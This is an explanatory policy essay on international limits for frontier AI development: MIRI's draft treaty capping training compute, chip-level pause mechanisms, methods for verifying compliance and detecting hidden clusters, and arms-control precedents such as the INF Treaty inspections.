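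Other critics held that Anthropic had helped create the race it cited. Ruben Bloom recalled employees telling him in 2022 that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. Zvi writes that by 2026 its products were clearly the frontier, though he allows that it may never have strictly promised otherwise. A commenter, I.M.J. McInnis, complained that Amodei had publicly disparaged the idea of a pause and so helped cause the lack of political will that his company now gave as a reason.

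A defender on LessWrong replied that Anthropic promotes regulation by publishing its risks, stating what the whole industry should do and seeking outside reviewers. Williams and Freund consider these efforts too small, because a company that thinks only collective action will work should be pushing hard for it. If the critics are right about the history, a lone pause might still achieve little now, but Anthropic could not treat the race as something it had no part in creating.

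### Carlsmith's case for building the brakes

Carlsmith published his essay on restraint on 19 March 2026, less than a month after version 3.0. He wants humanity to "build the brakes" so that it can slow down if evidence shows that safety requires it. A single company can slow down by "burning a lead" (spending its head start on safety work) or by "dropping out" and falling behind. Appendix A commits Anthropic to burning a lead but not to dropping out. Carlsmith thinks neither is enough by itself, because leads may be short and whoever stays in the race still poses the danger.

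Carlsmith therefore looks mainly to collective restraint, which he thinks may be less hopeless than people assume. As in the earlier payoff table with the larger loss, holding back can be the best response to a rival who holds back. In his invented example, rushing ahead of such a rival raises the risk of human extinction from 10 to 50 percent. Anthropic's argument assumes the rival will rush, whereas Carlsmith asks how both sides could come to hold back.

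Delay has drawbacks even if everyone complies. People die each year whom a safe superintelligence might have saved, and other catastrophes remain possible. Carlsmith puts these background risks at about 0.75 percent a year for an individual and 0.1 percent for civilisation. On those figures, another year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks safety research could easily achieve that each year for several years, though maybe not for decades.

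He expects algorithmic progress to be one of the biggest obstacles in practice. He cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause would probably slow this progress, but AI that does research could speed it up. Surveillance strong enough to rule out secret research everywhere would itself be frightening.

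He worries most that successful restraint could concentrate power, for example if one state used military dominance to impose it or if all development moved into a single project. Democracies might also give up a lead to authoritarian rivals. He is more hopeful about regulation within a country, where an agency can approve a company's next step without building AI itself, much as aviation regulators certify aircraft. Internationally, he guesses that a large coalition controlling compute could be reasonably confident of preventing potentially world-ending AI for at least a few years. He thinks those would be the most valuable years for safety research anyway.

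## The draft treaty to cap training compute

The superintelligence statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition but did not describe one. The following month, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles with a commentary on each. Scher and colleagues presented a shorter version at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

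Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, argue in a 2025 book that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. The treaty therefore aims for a long halt, potentially lasting decades. It also offers a way around Ball's complaint that any legal definition of superintelligence would cover systems people want. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but inspectors would not have to apply that definition, because any unauthorised training above the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence.

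### The thresholds

Member countries would ban new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. For a run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The inspectors would examine the code and data and check that the developer used only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no approval.

Under the draft treaty, people could keep using existing models but could not give them more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of further training. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Many of these are free to download, so Scher and colleagues think it is too late to stop people running them.

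The limit for new models is well below the compute used to train frontier models. The hypothetical model in the opening section, at 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, would use 120 times the permitted amount. Even DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, used about three times as much as the limit allows. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and because better methods will produce more capable models with the same compute. They call their numbers guesses that need further study. The treaty's technical body could also exempt larger runs that it considers safe, for example in medicine or for self-driving cars.

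### Why the limit falls on compute

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Their draft treaty caps training compute instead, because a developer can estimate a run's compute in advance, and the chips that supply it are expensive physical objects that come from very few places.

Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three plants can run the manufacturing process that most AI chips use. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines those plants need to print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Two or three companies dominate the market for the specialised memory that AI chips use. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk on an earlier draft, Scher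 (2025) guessed that about three factories make all the main processors, so inspectors could count everything that leaves them, though he called the number speculative. China is building its own supply chain.

Under the draft, inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and a plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another but not to outsiders. The rules for chipmaking machines are stricter, because a country could otherwise join, build up an industry and then leave. Taiwan is an awkward case because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and suggest a similar arrangement.

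Large clusters of chips are also hard to hide. One H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about as much power as an average American home. A site with 100,000 of them needs heavy transmission lines that are visible in satellite images. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000.

The treaty would cover any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the thresholds exclude most household and personal use. Within 120 days, each country would have to find all its covered clusters, register them and bring them into monitored facilities. Large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site, but would still own them and could use them remotely.

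### From a threshold to chips and days

The limit of 16 chips follows from the training thresholds. An H100 performs up to 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP a second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. A training run might achieve half the 8-bit top speed, or 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP a second per chip. At that rate, 16 chips perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP a second.

At that speed, someone with the largest unmonitored cluster could reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the level at which a run needs approval, in about 7.3 days. Reaching 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the level that the treaty bans outright, would take about two years.

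| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Deadline for registration | Difficulty of finding it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Hard below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Challenging |

These deadlines come from an appendix, which gives the smallest clusters much longer than the 120 days in the treaty's own text. They roughly match the running times, so a cluster of almost any size would come under monitoring at about the time it could first complete a forbidden run.

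The treaty's weak spot is a hidden cluster of around 1,000 chips, which would cost about $30 million at 2025 prices and use about as much electricity as 1,000 homes. Scher and colleagues are not sure that anyone would find it. They also estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, so the chips for such a cluster are available. But a model just above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would probably not be dangerous, because dozens of models are already past that level, and the same 1,000 chips would need more than three years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The low threshold therefore leaves a margin for clusters that inspectors miss, although algorithmic progress would shrink it.

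### Limits on research

A cap on compute would not stop progress by itself. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) points out that better data and algorithms would keep improving models even under a cap below current levels. The draft treaty therefore restricts research as well.

The restrictions would cover methods that make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, ways to train a model across scattered sites, and improvements to AI chips. The treaty would also forbid funding, teaching or publishing the work it prohibits outright. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal.

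Enforcement would depend on tracking AI researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and that only a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. Inspectors could interview former AI researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Controls on knowledge have some precedent. Since 1946, American law has treated nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment it is created, even by a private citizen. But as Scher notes, the courts have never settled whether that is constitutional.

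The research ban is the least convincing part of the plan. Scher calls its verification a "question mark". A secret project on an alternative approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers, and the surveillance needed to find it would be the kind Carlsmith finds frightening. Yet the plan needs the ban, because without it the compute limit would have to keep falling until it covered consumer machines.

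### Who decides and who enforces

The United States and China would form an executive council, and either could veto any decision. Other countries might join later. A technical body would run the system day to day. In an emergency its director could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

A country that suspected another of cheating could request an inspection of a particular site, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours of the council calling for it. But the council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Blocking an inspection would look suspicious, and both governments would still have their own satellites and spies. Even so, the veto is a serious gap, because these two countries would be the most capable of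 running a secret project.

Enforcement would begin with diplomacy, sanctions, asset freezes and visa bans. If these failed, members could sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Other members would agree not to retaliate. All of this would also apply to countries that had left or never joined.

Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions. The threat of air strikes may be credible against a small country, but attacking China or the United States for breaking the agreement would risk nuclear war. The treaty would hold between those two only if each preferred joint restraint to a race,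 as in the earlier payoff table with the larger loss.

### A workable plan that governments don't want

Scher and colleagues believe that the plan would be "technically sufficient" to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it today, but they say that the political will to adopt it does not exist.

The case that the treaty is technically feasible depends on the concentrated chip supply chain, the visibility of large data centres and the small number of leading researchers. Most of the treaty's mechanisms have precedents. For example, international inspectors monitor more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, and the American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial power plant. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that although precedents show a mechanism is possible, they don't show that it would work for AI.

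Nobody has tested the combination, and Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, say the field lacks a structured method for judging whether such proposals are enforceable. They suggest checking whether a plan stops people acquiring computing capacity outside the control system, detects any that exists and prevents capacity inside the system from escaping. By that test, the draft looks strong on new chips and very large sites, but doubtful on clusters of a thousand chips or fewer. Calling it "technically sufficient" is therefore an informed judgement based on uneven evidence.

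The draft lets people keep running existing models, which is safe only if those models can't do much of the work of building superintelligence themselves. Scher and colleagues thought this was true in August 2025, but models have improved a great deal since. If it stops being true, inspectors will have to police inference as well as training, which would be harder and more invasive.

Scher and colleagues say that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They believe leaders would act if they understood the danger, since governments do not accept anything close to a 10 percent chance of catastrophe from nuclear power. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* reports that members of both houses of Congress have asked what legislation would help, though this shows interest rather than support.

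The argument can persuade only leaders who accept something like the 10 percent figure, and experts disagree about it. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task, but most gave a lower chance.

Because governments won't sign the full treaty now, Scher and colleagues sketch a possible route to it in six stages:

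1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI cyberattacks against critical infrastructure.
2. The two governments set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential information about their most important systems and give notice of large training runs.
3. They negotiate the limits and test methods of verification.
4. The treaty takes effect.
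5. The world uses the time to work on AI safety and on problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power.
6. Developers build superintelligence safely.

The early stages require little, which makes them more feasible politically, but they also take time. Scher warns that a government expecting inspectors in a year might build a secret data centre first. Going slowly may therefore make agreement more likely but the eventual treaty harder to enforce.

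### What the treaty would cost

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that people would go without the benefits of more capable AI, perhaps for decades, and that companies and investors would lose money. Scher compares this with the ban on CFCs, a market of about $10 billion, whereas Nvidia's shares alone were worth $4 trillion in August 2025. Sales and share prices are not directly comparable, but even after roughly adjusting for this, he estimates that the AI industry is about thirty times the size of the CFC market.

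The United States would also give up its lead over China, which Scher and colleagues put at around six months and Finke at seven. An official who fears extinction from AI would see this as a small sacrifice, but one who doesn't would see a treaty that lets a rival catch up and gives it a veto.

Inspections could leak secrets. Developers would have to show foreign inspectors all the code and data for any monitored run, and the treaty would cover military and intelligence data centres too. The draft forbids inspectors to remove data, and it allows less physical access at sensitive sites. But a secret project would probably be at one of those sites, so protecting secrets there makes cheating harder to rule out.

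Governments could also abuse the power to track researchers and centralise chips. Scher and colleagues reply that the current path is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of it. This is a good answer if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, the world would live under surveillance long before it faced the danger. Ball's warning about a global cartel of governments also applies to a council of two states that decides who may train which models.

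### A limit inside the chip

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposed a different design, called a Compute Pause Button. It also includes export controls, production limits and a chip registry, but its distinctive feature is that the hardware itself would enforce the cap.

One version would give each chip a licence for a fixed amount of computation. A licence for 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP would last an H100 about 12 days at the speed used above. When the licence ran out, the chip would stop or slow down sharply until an authority renewed it. Governments could therefore pause training by refusing renewals.

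Al Ramiah and colleagues admit that most of these chip controls are not ready. Companies could add licensing to existing chips through a software update within about a year, but a well-resourced attacker might bypass it. Tamper-proof hardware that counts FLOP would need several more years of research, and a developer might still evade it by splitting a large run into small ones. Another option is to limit how fast chips exchange data, but DeepMind researchers have shown how to train models with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

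The Pause Button takes most of its mechanisms from earlier MIRI work, so it is not independent support for the MIRI plan. The main difference is timing. Scher and colleagues think sufficiently secure chips are two to five years away, so they would start with inspectors in data centres. The Pause Button would eventually need fewer inspectors, but someone has to develop the hardware first. Money and engineering could remove that obstacle but would not supply the political will, which Al Ramiah and colleagues also say they do not assume.

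### How a cap would end

In the 2023 debate, Barnett worried that governments would find a pause hard to end. The MIRI draft does little to address this concern, since it has no time limit and loosening it would require the consent of both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for lifting the restrictions but leave the details open. The conditions include years of success in solving alignment problems, expert consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored development project.

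Finke reports that some people see the lack of agreed exit conditions as a barrier to any treaty. A government that signs an open-ended cap cannot tell whether it is giving up five years of progress or fifty. A rival might also block the lifting of the cap for its own advantage, whatever the state of safety research. On this view, a cap is infeasible because no sensible government would sign it, even if inspectors could enforce it perfectly.

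Earlier treaties suggest that an undefined end date need not stop countries from signing. Finke examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that set criteria for deciding when its goal had been met. Most instead let a country leave after giving notice. Governments signed them anyway, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty has about 190 members. But most countries gave up little by forgoing nuclear weapons, whereas AI could greatly benefit all of them, so an undefined end date may deter more countries from capping compute.

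Good exit conditions are hard to write. A fixed date is easy to check, but it isn't tied to safety. Companies that expect the cap to expire could also prepare to rush ahead, which would recreate the overhang problem. A panel of experts could judge safety better, but governments might not accept its verdict. If the condition were a period without AI accidents, anyone who wanted to prolong the cap could cause an accident.

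Finke would postpone the question by capping compute for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. A country could leave on four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took to construct, so members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice, and a departing country would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking machines.

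The two designs differ most in what happens when the parties disagree. The MIRI draft keeps the cap in place, so a government that wants to resume development needs its rival's permission, whereas under Finke's plan that government only has to wait for the cap to lapse. This makes Finke's plan easier to sign, but Scher and colleagues doubt that five years would be enough to make superintelligence safe.

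## Whether hidden AI development could be detected

A treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted would hold only if each side could tell whether the other was cheating. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and the online magazine AI Frontiers took opposite positions on whether anyone can yet detect such cheating.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (4 June 2026) is mostly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors. Anthropic thinks it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and expects that it would do so itself if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. But it doubts that they could check on one another. It considers training runs "far easier to conceal than missile silos", and notes that their inputs have many other uses and that a developer who secretly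 carried on could inherit the lead. Even detecting a breach, which is easier than verifying compliance, would therefore be much harder than it was for earlier weapons. Anthropic accepts that verification is possible in principle, citing the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, but says that such regimes took decades to build and that there isn't that much time now.

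AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) replied on 5 August that governments need no new technology. It proposes whole-lab inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside frontier companies in each other's countries. They could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but could not change anything. AI Frontiers thinks sceptics have been waiting for devices that reveal only whether a rival is complying. It doesn't dispute that such devices are not yet secure against a determined government. It argues that inspectors with full access could start much sooner, so only political will is missing.

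Whole-lab inspection would catch cheating inside a known company. AI Frontiers relies on counting chips to catch projects at undeclared sites.

### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024) surveyed the available verification methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They assumed that the violator was a government willing to spend billions of dollars to evade detection.

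| Method | What it can show | What it can miss | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Production and sales records | How many new AI chips exist and who received them | Chips that changed hands before counting began | A registry could take less than a year |
| Satellite and electricity data | Where the largest data centres are | Small or scattered sites, and what any site is doing | Available now |
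| On-site inspection | Whether the declared chips are there | Undeclared sites | Possible now, given access |
| Logs of chip use | What the operator recorded the chips as doing | False or missing entries | Logs exist, but checking them securely needs research |
| Monitoring built into chips | Where a chip is, and perhaps what it is doing | Chips without the device, or with broken security | At least two years away in late 2024 |

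New chips are easier to trace because they come from so few factories. Auditors would compare the makers' records with the chips that companies declare. The existing stock is harder to trace because makers had already sold millions of chips by 2024, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of where they went. If the world had 10 million AI chips (an invented figure) and auditors accounted for 99 percent of them, 100,000 would be missing. If someone linked those together, they could complete the training run described in the opening section in about 35 days.

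Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, few of which are likely to hold AI chips, and AI chips are hard to tell from other computers at a distance. They think a search might work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered, a more cautious estimate than the 10,000 that Scher and colleagues suggested a year later. A search also becomes less useful as developers get better at training one model across scattered sites, because a cheat could then avoid building anything large. Inspectors might have to monitor sites with only a few thousand chips.

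At each declared site, inspectors would check a random sample of chips and install cameras so that nobody could remove chips between visits. Alternatively, servers around the world could estimate a chip's location by sending it messages and timing the replies. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could make another machine reply in its place.

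One solution is to fit existing chips with a secure processor, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers would need one or two years to develop this and another year to produce and install it. Each government would also need confidence that the other had not built in a secret way around the device.

### Working out what the chips are doing

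Inspectors who knew where every chip was would still not know whether a data centre was using its chips to answer customers' questions or to train a new model. They could start with the job logs that operators already keep, then re-run some of the jobs and compare the results to catch false entries. The operator would then try to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remained for a forbidden training run.

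A lower compute limit requires more complete logs. At the speed assumed for the draft treaty, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP takes about 280,000 hours on H100 chips. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so it would have to account for more than 96 percent of them to rule out such a run. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes 28 million chip-hours, so the site could not finish one in a month even if inspectors knew nothing about its work. Several sites could also pool their unexplained time. Ten such sites that each left 1 percent unexplained would together have 720,000 chip-hours a month, enough for two runs of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

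Re-running jobs requires a data centre that both governments trust not to leak their code, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Inspectors could instead try to infer the work from a site's power consumption, but a government could probably disguise the work. Limiting communication between chips is cruder but looks more promising. Inspectors could let a group of 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but give them only a slow link to the outside. The group could still run a model, which sends out only text when answering questions, but could hardly contribute to a large training run, in which chips must exchange huge amounts of data. This needs only minor changes to existing technology, although training methods that use less communication, like those from DeepMind mentioned earlier, would make the limit less effective.

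In *Verification for International AI Governance*, researchers at the University of Oxford think that governments could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme they describe would require special hardware in each data centre and a shared facility that both sides had checked.

Scher and Thiergart offer support to both sides of the dispute. They call research on AI verification "nascent" and say that most of the methods they examined need years of work. But they think governments could probably verify many agreements very soon if they had to, because physical access can often replace missing technology.

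Whole-lab inspection is the most extensive form of that idea. According to AI Frontiers, most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes and log their experiments. Inspectors could use AI to search these records, look first at the jobs using the most compute, and question the people running them. They could also enforce distinctions that a device inside a chip could hardly make. For example, they might allow extra training that makes a model harder to misuse but forbid training that makes it broadly more capable, or limit how long AI agents may do research unsupervised.

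### Research on a handful of chips

Hidden research is harder to find than hidden training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers created around half of the new methods behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Eight H100s is half the size of the largest cluster that the draft treaty would leave unregistered, and Scher knows of no way to find every such cluster reliably.

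Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so a secret research group would eventually want a big cluster. If inspectors reviewed the code for all training on monitored clusters, they might spot the group's unfamiliar methods when it tried to scale up. This check would fail if the group had a large data centre of its own. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

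Scher catalogues 28 measures and expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective against covert projects. He suggests rewarding informants as the American financial regulator does. It gives them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could also offer informants and their families asylum. These measures need not catch everyone. He guesses that a legal ban would cut total frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, because most people and investors obey the law, though he calls the figure speculative.

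Whistleblowing depends on a secret project having staff who might report it. At present such a project needs both chips and people with rare skills. Once AI systems can do the research, it will need mainly chips, and far fewer people will be able to report it. This gives some support to Anthropic's complaint about the lack of time, because cheating would become harder to detect just as AI became able to improve itself.

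### Admitting a rival's inspectors

Many critics think the real obstacle is getting governments to accept inspections. The Internet Governance Project, which studies internet policy, argues in *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) that states would not want to expose their advanced software and hardware to foreign inspectors. The group had earlier promoted a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks, and it learned from that experience that knowing what to do is easier than getting rival states to commit to it.

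Goldstein (2026) says in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that Anthropic understated the barriers to a pause. He wrote the article for the Council on Foreign Relations, but it gives only his own views. Anthropic itself named most of the barriers he lists, including the shortage of time and the need to cover every important developer. He adds that Anthropic never mentions China, which he thinks is unlikely to cooperate, and that nobody could enforce a pause without controlling the chip supply chain. He is probably right about the supply chain, but it also makes it possible to count chips.

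Sheehan (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, writes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably not possible at the moment. He would settle for talks in which each side learns how seriously the other has thought about a danger. Such talks could correct some false assumptions about a rival, but they would not verify that either side was keeping to a limit.

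A government would have reasons to keep inspectors out even if it meant to comply. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that records of chip use could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing capacity, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support military work. The government must also consider what future AI might infer from the records it hands over now. It may therefore restrict access, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying and more inclined to demand further access. AI that is better at catching violations can make the problem worse, because it is also better at extracting secrets.

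AI Frontiers replies that inspection would reveal little that a rival cannot already get. Researchers change employers, publish their work and discuss breakthroughs on company chat systems, while foreign governments can bribe insiders or break into networks. If a country tried to race ahead, its rival would soon be using the same methods.

This has some merit, because the RAND report cited earlier found that companies cannot currently protect their models against the most capable state hackers. But a spy often gets only fragments and may lose access at any time. An inspector who can read all of a company's code and messages could put together the whole method and also learn where the company is vulnerable to attack. The leading company would lose more than the one behind it, because it knows more. The secrets might be of limited use while both sides kept to the agreement, but if the agreement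 collapsed, the country that had been behind could resume development almost level with the leader.

The reply also weakens the case for such intrusive inspection. If AI companies leak information as badly as AI Frontiers believes, intelligence agencies may already be able to tell whether a rival laboratory is breaking a limit, and governments could manage with less access.

### What inspectors did under the INF Treaty

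Both sides cite nuclear arms control. Anthropic uses the INF Treaty to show how long verification takes to build. AI Frontiers notes that Russian and American inspectors visited each other's military bases and counted warheads by hand for more than two decades.

American and Soviet negotiators discussed the INF Treaty from 1980 to 1983 and again from 1985 to 1987, so the talks took less than a decade. Anthropic's "decades" makes sense if the count begins earlier. In 1951, 36 years before the treaty was signed, the CIA was already weighing what inspectors would find in the Soviet Union against what Soviet inspectors would learn in America. Inspections began within about a month of the treaty's entry into force. Soviet officials counted 108 American inspections in the first six weeks, the Federation of American Scientists reports. By the time inspections ended in 2001, the two sides had carried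 out 1,391 of them, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *INF Treaty Inspection Regime Successfully Concluded* (2001), and had eliminated 2,692 missiles.

The inspectors made many visits, but their access was limited. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, a banned missile, and was still assembling the SS-25, a permitted one with a similar first stage. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes how the Americans told them apart. Up to 30 inspectors could live at the site and watch its exits day and night, but they could not enter the factory. They weighed and measured any rail car big enough to hold a banned missile, and scanned the missile inside its canister. The second stage was 2.87 metres long on an SS-20 and 3.07 metres on an SS-25. Eight times a year, the inspectors could have a canister opened. Soviet inspectors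 kept a similar watch on a former rocket motor plant in Utah.

As AI Frontiers suggests, later treaties on long-range missiles let inspectors count the warheads on selected missiles. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, and inspectors could not read the designers' correspondence.

Whole-lab inspection is closer to the failed US proposal, in the first round of INF talks, for inspections "anytime, anywhere" at missile-related sites. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, recount that the Soviet Union refused, and that American officials eventually realised they could not accept their own proposal because they feared Soviet inspectors would learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. In the second round, the Americans asked for access to only one production site, and devised a way for a sensor to identify banned missiles without revealing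 the details of permitted ones. They knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but thought the arrangement was good enough. Soviet leaders decided that their military objected to inspections mainly because it wanted to hide waste and incompetence.

### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman argue that the fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain arms races, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting its rival inspect it. But the rival will also see other things, so an agreement needs enough openness to catch cheating without making the host easier to attack or overtake.

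Their model expresses this with a few quantities. A state that secretly arms pays a cost *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it succeeds, its rival finds out anyway. If it fails, monitoring reveals the attempt with probability *τ*. *S* is the largest reward that the rival can offer for compliance, and *G* is what the state gains from success, compared with what it would get if its rival caught it and the deal ended. Leaving out a small discount for future payoffs, a deal can prevent cheating if

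[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the expected profit from cheating. With the invented values *λ* = 0.1, *S* = 10, *G* = 60 and *k* = 1, the expected profit is 5, so monitoring must catch at least 44 percent of failed attempts. If satellites and spies would catch only 20 percent, the state must admit inspectors.

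But the more inspectors learn, the more the rival might gain by abandoning the deal and exploiting that knowledge. If that became worthwhile once monitoring caught more than 60 percent, a deal would be possible between 44 and 60 percent. If it became worthwhile at 30 percent, no level of inspection would satisfy both sides, even though both would be better off with a deal.

The naval powers faced this problem between the world wars. They agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build in open dockyards where spies could watch them. They could not agree to limit aircraft, because civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers. Inspectors could have checked the factories, but Britain feared that inspections would reveal how low its military stocks had fallen.

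A site with 100,000 chips is about as hard to hide as a battleship, so satellites, spies and chip records might be enough to police a cap on the very largest training runs. Anthropic's comparison with missile silos is therefore too pessimistic about those runs. But the work inside the site is as ambiguous as the output of an aircraft factory, so limits on research, or on further training of existing models, would need inspectors with much deeper access. AI Frontiers is too optimistic about the finer rules it wants inspectors to enforce.

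Negotiators might make these finer rules more acceptable by finding an equivalent of the scanner at Votkinsk. Scher suggests that an AI system could read a company's code and report only violations to the human inspectors. The inspectors would need to know that the system had seen all the code and that nobody had tricked or corrupted it, which is difficult to establish today. Coe and Vaynman suggest neutral inspectors who would disclose only whether a state was complying. Each government would have to trust that its rival had not recruited any of them. Evaluators from a company's own country, whom some Americans wanted to embed in AI companies in autumn 2026, would pose less risk of leaks but would not by themselves reassure a foreign rival.

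### Military sites

The proposal for whole-lab inspection focuses on companies, but a government could move forbidden work to a military site. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* raised this problem and expected national security agencies to resist giving up an advantage. The reply was that governments could count chips to make sure no secret site had enough to matter. If a country refused access to a site other countries knew about, they could treat the refusal as grounds for sabotage, much as they respond to suspicious uranium enrichment plants.

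Iraq shows the danger of treating a refusal to allow inspections as proof of guilt. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, yet it continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein feared for his safety, since inspections of his palaces would have exposed how his guards protected him. The CIA had in fact infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials assumed that he was hiding weapons, and this mistake contributed to the 2003 invasion. A government that keeps AI inspectors out of a military data centre might likewise be protecting war plans rather than hiding a forbidden training run.

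Exempting military sites is another option. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Critics saw this as a serious flaw. Coe and Vaynman reply that Iran might never have accepted a deal with perfect transparency, and that partial transparency may be enough. For AI, exempting sites with 1,000 chips would be far less risky than exempting sites with 100,000, provided that outsiders could confirm the number.

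The MIRI draft gives inspectors more limited access to sensitive sites, as a compromise between inspecting them fully and exempting them. The commentary in *Article VII* (If Anyone Builds It) warns that such arrangements could harm the treaty if countries came to see them as unfair.

### How much doubt to accept

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Each government was deciding how much uncertainty it would accept, and as Daley points out, science did not dictate either number. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

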